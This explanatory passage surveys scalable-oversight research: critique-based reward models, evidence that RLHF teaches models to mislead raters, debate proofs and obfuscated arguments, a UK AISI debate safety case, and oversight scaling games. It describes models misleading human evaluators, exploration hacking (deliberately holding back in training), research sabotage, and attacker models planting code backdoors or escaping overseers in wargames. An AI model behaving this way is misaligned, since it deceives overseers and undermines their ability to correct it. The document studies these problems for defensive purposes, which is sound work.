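The researchers' reward models write a critique of two answers and then choose between them. Developers usually train such models by rewarding the correct choice. But with only two options, a model will often choose correctly after writing a bad critique, and training then reinforces that critique. The researchers therefore wanted to reward the critique as well. Of their 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 included critiques written by people.

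From the human critiques, a helper model learned to list the points that a good critique of a particular pair should cover. It then checked a generated critique against the list, and scored it as

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

where $m$ is the number of points the critique got right, $u$ the number it left out and $e$ the number it got wrong. A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 6/9, or about 0.67. It earned this extra credit only if it also led to the correct choice, so that the reward model could not gain by writing plausible critiques that supported the wrong answer.

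Li and colleagues then used each of four reward models to train a copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 100 steps. The table shows each reward model's average accuracy on seven tests of judging, and how the copy trained with it scored on one test of following instructions (IFEval) and two of general helpfulness.

| How the reward model learned | Accuracy as a judge | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
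|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before this training | | 84.84 | 39.63 | 15.24 |
| From correct choices only | 67.44 | 83.73 | 40.54 | 19.19 |
| Also from consistency with human critiques | 66.60 | 83.55 | 40.21 | 18.87 |
| Also from similarity to human critiques | 67.21 | 84.10 | 40.43 | 19.74 |
| Also from the list of points (EnGRICH) | 70.32 | 87.06 | 42.80 | 21.43 |

The most accurate judge produced the best model on all three tests. The other three judges were about equally accurate, and the models they trained performed about equally well. All three made the model slightly worse at following instructions. Learning from human critiques did not always improve a reward model's judging, since two of the reward models that learned from them judged no better than the one that learned only from choices.

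This is encouraging evidence that better judging leads to better models. But the gains over the reward model trained only on choices were just 2–3 points, and the result should be repeated with other models. People contributed only preferences and critiques written beforehand, and models did the judging during training. The study therefore compares better and worse model judges rather than people with and without help.

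### Training on approval, and a challenge to the evidence

The first section described two training runs by Wen and colleagues in which people became more likely to approve wrong answers. Their third run used a reward model fitted to human judgements from the debate study by Khan and colleagues, whose judges had no time limit.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training | Change in all answers approved |
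|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements from Khan's study | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Story questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators seemed to be trying at least as hard, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but was easier to reject because its mistake was easy to find.

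Here too, people judged the models' answers only after training.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later reviewed the code and experiments. They concluded that much of the result may be due to major bugs, which made the training setup unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed these problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

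This challenge makes the percentages much less useful as an estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. The comparison with training on actual correctness is still evidence that the reward was at fault. But if bugs made that reward worse than a normal one, the size of the effect is specific to the faulty setup. The mathematics of RLHF supports the argument that training exploits whatever raters miss more strongly than these experiments do.

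### What training selects when the rater has help

Giving the rater a helper doesn't remove this incentive. Training will now favour the errors that the rater and the helper both miss.

How much harm this does depends on how often the model can find a right answer. Suppose a rater alone catches 70% of wrong answers and a rater with help catches 95%, and neither rejects a right one. Suppose also that training simply stops the model from writing anything the rater would reject, and leaves the proportions of the remaining answers unchanged. The share of wrong answers after training would then be:

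| Problems | Wrong before training | Wrong after, rater alone | Wrong after, rater with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 40% | 17% | 3% |
| Harder | 99% | 97% | 83% |

The help is very valuable on the easier problems. It makes little difference on the harder ones, because undetected wrong answers are still about five times as common as right ones. In all four cases, the raters would approve everything the trained model wrote, so a developer could not use their approval to tell which case applied. A rise in the share of wrong answers that people approve, which Wen and colleagues measured, therefore does not by itself show that a model has become worse. In the easier case with help, that share rises from 5% to 100% while the model improves greatly.

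The example may overstate how much the help achieves, since training can also make undetected errors more common or produce new ones. Much depends on how often the helper and the rater miss the same errors. In the prover experiment, contractors became less accurate on the sneaky solutions as training went on, although training rewarded those solutions only for fooling a small model. This is weak evidence from another flawed pilot, but it suggests that a flaw one model misses may also be hard for people to see.

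A helper can also do well on planted flaws but badly on flaws that emerge from training. Wen and colleagues adapted a method that detects wrong programs from a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on their own trained model. CriticGPT, which was trained mainly on bugs that people had planted, could have the same weakness. Kirchner and colleagues regularly retrained their verifier on the current model's mistakes, but doing the same here would need an answer key.

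### Leike's report on hard fuzzy tasks

The most obvious tasks without an answer key are what Jan Leike calls hard fuzzy tasks, which are difficult and have no clear right answer, such as deciding which research idea is worth pursuing. He reported in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that his team at Anthropic had not made much progress on them, even though they were the focus of its scalable oversight research for a good part of 2025.

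Leike wrote that the team did not really know why. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so techniques that work by adding reasoning don't help. For example, people might agree on which of two poems they prefer, which gives researchers a label to test against. But if they decide on a first impression, a critic's long analysis may not help a judge predict that label. Tasks that do benefit from careful thought, such as assessing a new theory, may have no trusted label.

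If this guess is right, the disappointing results reflect the available tests more than the techniques. But the techniques might also fail on fuzzy tasks that do need reasoning, perhaps because judges cannot tell a good argument from a persuasive one when no quotation or test can settle the question. Leike's post does not name the techniques or give results that would help decide between these explanations.

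He hopes to avoid part of the problem by giving automated researchers a carefully written rubric, training them against it, and revising it until it is hard to exploit. The people revising it would still have to notice when bad research scored highly.

Researchers could test his guess by having judges assess, with and without help, old research proposals whose results are now known. Careful reasoning should make a difference in this task, and the judgements could be checked at least roughly against the results. If help improved the judgements, researchers could train a model on the aided ones and see whether it chose better projects.

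## What the proofs about debate guarantee

The 2018 result that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE assumes perfect play and debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting example, a Bob with limited computing power might know that Alice's total is wrong without knowing which half of the range she miscounted.

Kovařík and Carey examined a different limit in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). In their model, debaters take turns revealing single facts about the world to a judge who has time for only a few. A debater with a wrong answer can then gain by confusing the judge, or by stalling until the debate ends.

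Nobody expected trained models to have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* (2020) that the hope was for models to learn clever ways of handling problems too large to write out, and for a debate to reveal just enough of this knowledge for a person to check. They came to think this too optimistic after running debates between people and finding a dishonest tactic they couldn't defeat.

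### A flaw that nobody can find

Suppose Alice says that a number $N$ is prime, when it is actually the product of two different secret primes, each several hundred digits long. Any number that isn't prime has a divisor no larger than its square root, so she splits the numbers from 2 to $\sqrt{N}$ into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor of $N$. She is right about 999 of them, because the smaller prime is the only divisor of $N$ between 2 and $\sqrt{N}$.

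Bob can run a quick test that shows $N$ is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a divisor, and no known method could find one in a reasonable time. He has to pick a range at random, so he will almost certainly challenge a true claim and lose. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, which makes this an obfuscated argument.

Bob could tell the judge that there must be a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say this about a sound argument too. Suppose two arguments each have 1,000 steps, and one of them contains a single bad step. In both cases the opponent insists that there is a flaw but can't say where. If the judge checks ten steps at random, they will all be correct in the sound argument, and 99% of the time they will all be correct in the flawed one too.

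Barnes and Christiano don't think the example with prime numbers would cause real trouble. A judge could learn that finding divisors is much harder than running the test, and so ignore Bob's failure to find one. They were more worried by physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string. They could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, as follows:

1. Start with the answer to defend.
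2. Choose a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the claim would support the answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly have made it.
4. Defend this claim in the same way, and keep going.

Eventually the debater either defends something true or has a set of false assumptions from which the wrong answer follows easily. The debater doesn't need to know which assumptions are false.

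The honest arguments were also long and fragile. In one case, Barnes and Christiano had written out about 30 claims and were less than halfway through the argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano think this is probably unreasonable to expect.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if a random search would find its flaws. They think the same problem affects iterated amplification, of which recursive reward modelling is a version, because it also depends on splitting a hard question into parts. A random search could find the flaws if the argument is short enough to search, or robust enough that it fails only if it has many flaws. Researchers have since tried both approaches in proofs about debate.

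### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, try the first. They treat the AI's work as a series of steps that follow written instructions, with some steps calling for human judgement. In one of their examples, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students and has to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. The simplest version of their game works like this:

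1. Alice carries out the task and writes down every step. Where the instructions call for a judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. Bob wins if it is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

Bob can find any mistake by going through the steps himself. If the task takes $T$ steps, the honest side needs to do work proportional to $T \log T$, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This is only slightly more work than doing the task. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is.

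Since people disagree, a second version has Alice predict how likely a person is to give each answer. Suppose she says there is a 75% chance that a rater will see a clear flaw in a study, and Bob disputes this. Raters then assess the study, and Alice wins if roughly three quarters of them see the flaw.

Small errors in many such predictions could add up, so this version needs a condition on the task. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer must change by less than $K\delta$. The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$. If a conclusion requires 100 separate judgements all to be "yes", lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion to about 37%, so $K$ is more than 63. If the conclusion requires only a majority of the 100, the same change makes almost no difference.

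A fixed number of judgements can still be very large. Even with $K = 1$, the published version requires millions of samples of the one disputed judgement. A single run then guarantees the right verdict only 60% of the time, although repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises this figure.

The proofs also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. They allow those judgements to vary at random, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions, which is the kind of error that training amplifies.

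The most restrictive condition is that Alice must be able to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about this research, points out that a model may solve a problem quickly with heuristics it learned from a vast amount of text, while an argument that people could check would be far too long to write.

Alice can write far less if she gives a short version of the solution and expands only the step that Bob disputes. If the solution has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 that a person can check, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But she can then include steps that neither debater can assess, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

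The same post suggests letting Bob give Alice a similar problem whose answer he already knows. In the prime number example, he could multiply two large primes and ask her to find a divisor of the result. If she couldn't, the judge would have good reason to doubt that she had searched her 1,000 ranges. This approach works for only some problems.

### Probabilities in place of objections

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try the second way out, which relies on robust arguments. Their game also changes who has to locate the mistake. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice, the prover, has to find a probability that he got wrong:

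1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They split that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

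In each round, Alice earns a reward if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his previous one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, the game compares his probability with the human judgement.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, and exactly one of them is false but neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true and also say that one of the ten must be false. Those statements are consistent, and they imply that Alice's main claim is false. Whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, so Bob's probability is only 10 percentage points too low. If she splits that subclaim the same way, his next probability will be about 1 point too low. Her rewards are small because she can't find a large error in Bob's probabilities, whereas in the earlier game she would almost certainly have won.

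#### The stability assumption

A dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a true claim by giving each of ten true subclaims a 90% chance and insisting that one of them is false. An honest Alice would earn little by showing that any one of his estimates was 10 points too low. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the main claim.

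They call a breakdown $\rho$-stable if the following holds for every $\varepsilon$. When each subclaim's answer has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong,

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho \cdot \varepsilon$$

If the conclusion is true only when all ten subclaims are, $\rho$ is 10, because a 10% doubt about each can make it certain that the conclusion is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, Bob has to reject a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. He therefore has to put the average chance of error in a favourable study at 25%, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are. If Alice knows the studies are sound, she can exploit such a large error in Bob's estimate.

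#### What they prove

There are two main guarantees for a debate with $d$ levels of subclaims:

- An honest Alice has an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob, however powerful, provided that she can answer every subclaim and her breakdown is stable.
- For any Alice, there is a Bob who limits her expected reward to roughly $1/\rho^{d+1}$ multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. He needs more computation than she does, but by a limited factor. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

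Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. She will do so nearly every time if training reaches an equilibrium in which she settles on a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can, and if the conditions for honest arguments hold on nearly every question. Developers could also tell from her average reward whether training had worked.

If Alice knows the right answer but has no stable argument for it, she loses. The game is less useful because it rejects some true answers this way, but instability doesn't make it accept false ones. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of unstable arguments, since a single bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical subclaims with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, and debating the rest.

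Stability also affects how much training the method needs. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, a useful signal appears after roughly $4^5$, or 1,024, debates. If Bob instead picked one of ten subclaims at random at each level, the signal would take about 100,000 debates to appear. For an argument that needs all ten subclaims to be true, $\rho$ is also 10 and the advantage disappears.

Bob's extra computation could be a serious obstacle. The proof's upper limit on it includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Real models might need much less, but for now the theory supports only arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

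The proof also doesn't provide a way to train Bob. It shows that a suitable Bob exists by describing a procedure that would construct him, but the procedure requires the correct answers, which would take an infeasible amount of computation to find. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces an equally good Bob. The guarantee also covers only average rewards across many debates, so the judge could still get any particular debate wrong.

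An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the authors later found and corrected it. One reader on the Alignment Forum was impressed by the formal work but didn't think it should greatly change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. That seems fair, because the proof protects against obfuscated arguments partly by excluding honest arguments that look like them.

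### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how much of a debate the judge has to inspect. They measure this in bits, each of which is a single 0 or 1 from the transcript or the original question. If a computation consists of $s$ simple logical operations, the judge needs to read at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. Reading Bob's message takes $\log_2 s$ bits, because that is how many it takes to identify one operation among $s$. The judge then reads Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs, which is three more bits. A computation with about a million operations needs 23 bits and one with about a billion needs 33, so doubling the size of the computation adds just one bit.

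A more general proof covers every problem that debate can settle with a fast judge. It shows that the judge needs to read a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Any problem whose answer depends on the whole question requires at least roughly this many bits, so the number can't be reduced much.

How much a judge has to read need not limit debate. But the general result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't help with flaws that Bob can't find. It also assumes that the judge never misreads anything. A human judge can check one logical operation in a moment, but might need hours to understand a single step in a legal or scientific argument.

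### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in May 2025, works out what such an argument would need if it relied on these proofs. Geoffrey Irving, who led the original debate paper, co-wrote the sketch and all three later proofs. Much of this theory therefore comes from a small group of researchers.

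In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for research. The danger is that the agent might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a sealed datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends out something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it this way during use. The table shows the four claims the company would have to defend and what could support each.

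| Claim | Mathematical support | Experiments or other checks | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the debate game well | A proof that good players exist with realistic computing power | Signs that further training brings little improvement | A way to show that the agent isn't holding back |
| Good play means mostly correct answers | A proof that a short debate gives nearly the same result as an exhaustive one | Trial debates that measure people's consistent errors | Evidence that the relevant arguments are stable |
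| The agent stays honest in use | None specific to debate | Checks that continued training works as planned | A method for settings where one mistake could be disastrous |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | A calculation of how many harmful actions to expect | Expert analysis of how the agent could cause harm | Assurance that separate runs can't coordinate |

The exhaustive debate in the second row would follow every argument and counterargument and have a judge assess them all. Nobody could run such a debate, so the company would have to argue on other grounds that the debate's results would be true. One worry is that Alice could use the same word in different senses in different subclaims. Each subclaim would then look correct to the judge who saw it, but the overall argument would be invalid. Cross-examination, in which Bob questions separate copies of Alice, can expose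 such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

The most serious gap in the first row is exploration hacking. A model could prevent training from reinforcing a strategy by deliberately never trying it. For example, it might avoid certain good counterarguments so that people wouldn't learn about them. Training would then appear to have settled even though better play was available. The sketch lists some ideas for detecting this but acknowledges that no reliable method is known yet. It also gives no evidence for its guess that exploration hacking is the main thing that could go wrong at this point.

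The fourth claim assumes that sabotage takes several bad actions. Suppose a run involves 1,000 actions, 0.1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage takes 20. An average of one bad action per run doesn't rule out sabotage, because one run in 20 could contain 20 bad actions while the others contain none. The company therefore needs evidence about how errors cluster as well as how often they occur.

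According to the sketch itself, the argument "is not strong with current techniques". For now, it is useful mainly for identifying what is missing. UK AISI's *Research Agenda* treats such guarantees as one part of a safety case, alongside tests of a model's behaviour and internal workings. UK AISI's *Debate Sequence* lists follow-up posts on consistent human errors, actions that are harmless individually but harmful together, and prover-estimator debate. Even after the 2026 correction to that proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the safety case "has a lot more holes to fill".

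### Assumptions that researchers could test now

Several of these assumptions don't need a superhuman model to test.

The 2023 proof assumes that models can predict human judgements. Researchers could measure how well current models do this by asking a model what share of raters will see a clear flaw in a study, and then asking the raters.

Barnes and Christiano showed that people can deliberately construct obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are hard to find. They did not show whether models learn to do this when training rewards them only for winning. Researchers could test this by training models to debate questions where the answers are known but flaws in the arguments are hard to find.

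Researchers could also measure stability by taking an argument that a model has split into subclaims, changing the answers to some of them, and counting how often the conclusion changes. Doing this for many real research questions would show whether most are like the drug studies, where a few errors do little harm, or depend on every step being correct.

Consistent human errors are easiest to measure in areas such as mathematics, where the right answer is available. The sketch warns that the results may not carry over to questions where it isn't, and developers need debate most for those questions.

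Researchers could test their methods for detecting exploration hacking on a model deliberately trained to hold back. They could also keep one debater fixed and continue training its opponent. In the sketch, if the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that counts as evidence against exploration hacking, but it is fairly weak evidence because the opponent might be holding back too.

The first claim, that training leads to good play, has had an early test. Researchers trained language models under the prover-estimator rules on multiple-choice questions that required several steps of reasoning and had known answers. The method failed, which they attribute to a mismatch between the theory's guarantees and the way language models learn in training, not merely to the experiments being too small. Other training methods might do better, but the result is a reason to doubt that training will easily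 reach a good equilibrium just because a proof shows that one exists.

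## Whether the help survives repetition and a wider capability gap

In recursive reward modelling, each trained helper has to help people judge a more capable successor. CriticGPT was at most one such step. If a step works, developers learn that people with a particular helper can judge a particular model. The next helper has a harder judging task and might fail.

Small failure rates add up over a series. In an invented example, a series has five steps, and each has a 95% chance of being sound, meaning that the new agent can be relied on to help with the next one. If steps fail independently and nobody ever corrects a failure, the chance that the whole series is sound is

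$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

One success is weak evidence that the true success rate is near 95%. A step that works half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single trial, but five such steps in a row would all work only about 3% of the time.

Now suppose developers check each new agent before using it as a helper, and repair any failure they find. A check that catches 80% of failures cuts the chance of an uncorrected failure from 5% to 1% per step, so the series is sound about 95% of the time. But the check may have the same blind spots as the helper. Suppose 60% of failures involve a kind of flaw that neither can recognise, and the check catches 80% of the rest:

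| Checks after each step | Series sound, no shared blind spot | Series sound, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 77% |
| One | 95% | 84% |
| Two, with the same blind spot but otherwise independent | 99% | 86% |
| Any number | Approaches 100% | Never above 86% |

A developer who tested the check on flaws outside the blind spot would measure 80% in both cases and expect the better result.

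The steps also may not be independent. If a single cause made all five always fail together, the series would be sound 95% of the time. Nobody has measured the real figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of frontier developers using such oversight protocols in production, so the evidence on repetition comes from experiments that resemble parts of the process.

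### Summaries of summaries

The closest of these experiments to training at several levels is an OpenAI project on summarising novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 as follows:

1. A program split each book into about 200 short passages.
2. The model summarised each passage. People wrote example summaries and chose between pairs of the model's own, and the researchers trained the model on both.
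3. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarised the result. People provided examples and choices for this task too.
4. The process continued until one summary covered the whole book, usually after three rounds of combining.

People could judge each summary without reading the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that each judgement would cost more than 50 times as much if people had to read the whole book first.

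The final test used 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two people read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 15% of the best model's summaries scored 5 and more than 5% scored 6, and some human summaries received the same scores. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events.

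Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than summaries at any single stage. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from level to level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage".

Raters at the next level compared each new summary with the summaries it was based on, without consulting the book. A rater who read about the marriage proposal would have had no reason to object to it, and might have marked down a summary that left it out. Wu and colleagues think fewer errors could have accumulated if raters had been allowed to consult the book, but this would have made the task harder, and the models could read only short texts.

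More training on the passages generally improved the summaries one level up, so fixing errors early helped. But training on every level worked no better than training on just the first group of passages and their combined summary, and the last large model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it.

Wu and colleagues say their method counts as a form of recursive reward modelling if the lower summaries are meant to help people evaluate the higher ones. That is fair up to a point, but the project split up one task and did not train a succession of stronger helpers. The same model worked at every level, and shortening ten summaries is much the same job as shortening a passage. People could also have judged the final summaries without help by reading the book, as they did in the test. The results are therefore good evidence of how errors spread through a divided task,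 but not of whether a model that people can only just judge will help them judge a better one.

### Critiques of critiques

Another hope is that judging gets easier with each level of criticism. Someone who can't check a long proof might still tell which of two reviewers has found a real mistake in it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. A first-order critic reads two answers and gives a verdict on the question. A second-order critic also reads two first-order critiques, and a third-order critic also reads two second-order ones. Everyone answers the original question, so the researchers could compare accuracy across levels.

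#### People judging people

In the first experiments, 32 graduates did all the work on 64 questions in each of five subjects. A second-order critique builds on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about five times the work of a single answer. The last two columns show the results of a majority vote that, by the researchers' estimate, took about the same total effort.

| Subject | One answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques |
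|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Maths | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Visual reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at both levels in every subject, and people became more confident, generally without taking longer. But the second level beat a vote among critiques by at most 4 points, and didn't beat it at all in Chinese reading. Since one question is worth 1.6 points, most of these differences amount to a question or two. The researchers tried third-order critiques in English and maths, where accuracy reached 67.2% and 93.8%, about 3 to 4 points better than the best vote.

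The participants were of similar ability, so these experiments had no capability gap. The results suggest that building on other people's reasoning helps, although ordinary voting achieves much of the same gain.

#### People judging models

The researchers then had the same people judge answers and critiques by two versions of Qwen2.5. The maths and English questions were harder this time, and the models did better on them than the people did. The figures in brackets give the accuracy of the models' outputs at the level people were judging.

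| Questions and model | Person alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B model | 43.8% | 53.1% (46.1%) | 56.3% (47.7%) | 54.7% (50.8%) |
| Maths, 72B model | 43.8% | 68.8% (63.3%) | 70.3% (61.7%) | 65.6% (64.1%) |
| English, 7B model | 34.4% | 59.4% (52.3%) | 67.2% (61.7%) | 64.1% (64.8%) |
| English, 72B model | 34.4% | 67.2% (65.6%) | 64.1% (65.6%) | 71.9% (68.0%) |

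People were more accurate than the outputs they were judging in 10 of the 12 comparisons, which is encouraging because people working alone were less accurate than the models. The case for recursion is weaker, because people's accuracy fell from the second level to the third in three of the four rows. If every set had 64 questions, each drop is only one to three questions and may be chance, but we would not expect these drops if each level made judging easier.

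#### Models judging models

Models did worst at this. In most cases, their critiques at any level did little to improve on their first answers. On maths questions that Qwen2.5-14B usually got wrong, three levels of criticism raised its accuracy only from 31.7% to 35.9%.

When that model read one right and one wrong answer, its critique reached the right answer 55.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% when both answers were wrong. Gemma 2 9B reached the right answer 13.6% of the time at the first level when both answers were also wrong, but only 2.7% of the time at the third level when both critiques it read were wrong. Extra rounds therefore rarely corrected a mistake that both inputs shared. These are small models by present standards, and Wen, Lou and colleagues suggest that training models specifically to criticise could help.

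### Four games between unequal models

None of these experiments measures how oversight changes as the capability gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using games in which an overseer model tries to stop an attacker model from achieving its goal.

The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, under which a player rated 400 points below its opponent should win about one game in eleven. They took each model's general ability from its Chatbot Arena rating and gave it separate ratings as overseer and as attacker in each game. They could then fit a line showing how much a model's skill in either role rises with its general ability.

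| Game | What the overseer has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, vote out one secret killer | Both roles improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | Judges improve on most sets of questions, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change to a program | Both roles improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
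| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseers improve, attackers barely change | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate's estimated success rate is hardly better than guessing. Elasky and colleagues mention in their summary of this research that debate had the highest success rate, and its lead is large, but the games have different baselines. A judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, while a random overseer would almost never win the other games.

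#### Why smaller steps may not help

The percentages in the table are estimates for a chain of overseers. At each step a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of success over $n$ steps is

$$p = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H_j - G_j)/400}}$$

where $G_j$ is the overseer's rating in the game at step $j$ and $H_j$ is the attacker's. Engels and colleagues calculated $p$ for different numbers of steps and reported the best result.

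Using more steps makes the gap at each step smaller but adds chances to fail. The next table applies the formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming for simplicity that general ability helps both roles equally. The first column shows how much the game would favour the overseer if both models were equally capable.

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
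|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Plans for recursive oversight often rely on keeping the capability gap between successive AI models small. In this model of oversight, that helps only if the overseer already has a clear advantage over an equally capable opponent, for example because evaluation is easier than production. If the two are evenly matched at equal capability, smaller steps make overall success less likely. Each step becomes easier, but its chance of success never exceeds 50%, and every step must succeed.

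#### How far the games resemble supervision

The models in these games had Chatbot Arena ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points. The figures for a 400-point gap are therefore extrapolated from the fitted lines, beyond any gap that Engels and colleagues tested. They also simulated only single steps and calculated the results for chains afterwards, and they warn that errors in a real chain could depend on each other.

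The games are simple too. The attackers deceived because they were prompted to, and in the wargames a third model determined the outcome. No people acted as judges, and no model was trained on the verdicts. The calculation also assumes that a model that loses a game becomes a trusted overseer, but catching a model's backdoor is no reason to trust that model with the next program. Engels and colleagues want to try their method on more realistic cases, such as RLHF. Until someone does, I would put little weight on the exact percentages and more on whether overseers or attackers gain more from extra ability.

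### Helpers that make the same mistakes

An obvious way to correct errors between steps is to have several different models check the work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much this adds. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

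$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 examples, which would be expected less than once if their errors were independent.

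Kohli deliberately included many examples on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not share. But the panel was also worth only about two votes when choosing the better of two answers, a task closer to RLHF.

The amount of overlap varies by task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent votes by the same formula. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 among three models forecasting events, compared with 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. Changing the type of judge may not be enough to avoid shared errors either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of automated judge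 made many of the same ones.

This could get worse along a chain, since each helper is supposed to be more capable than the last. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* cites *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) for the finding that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

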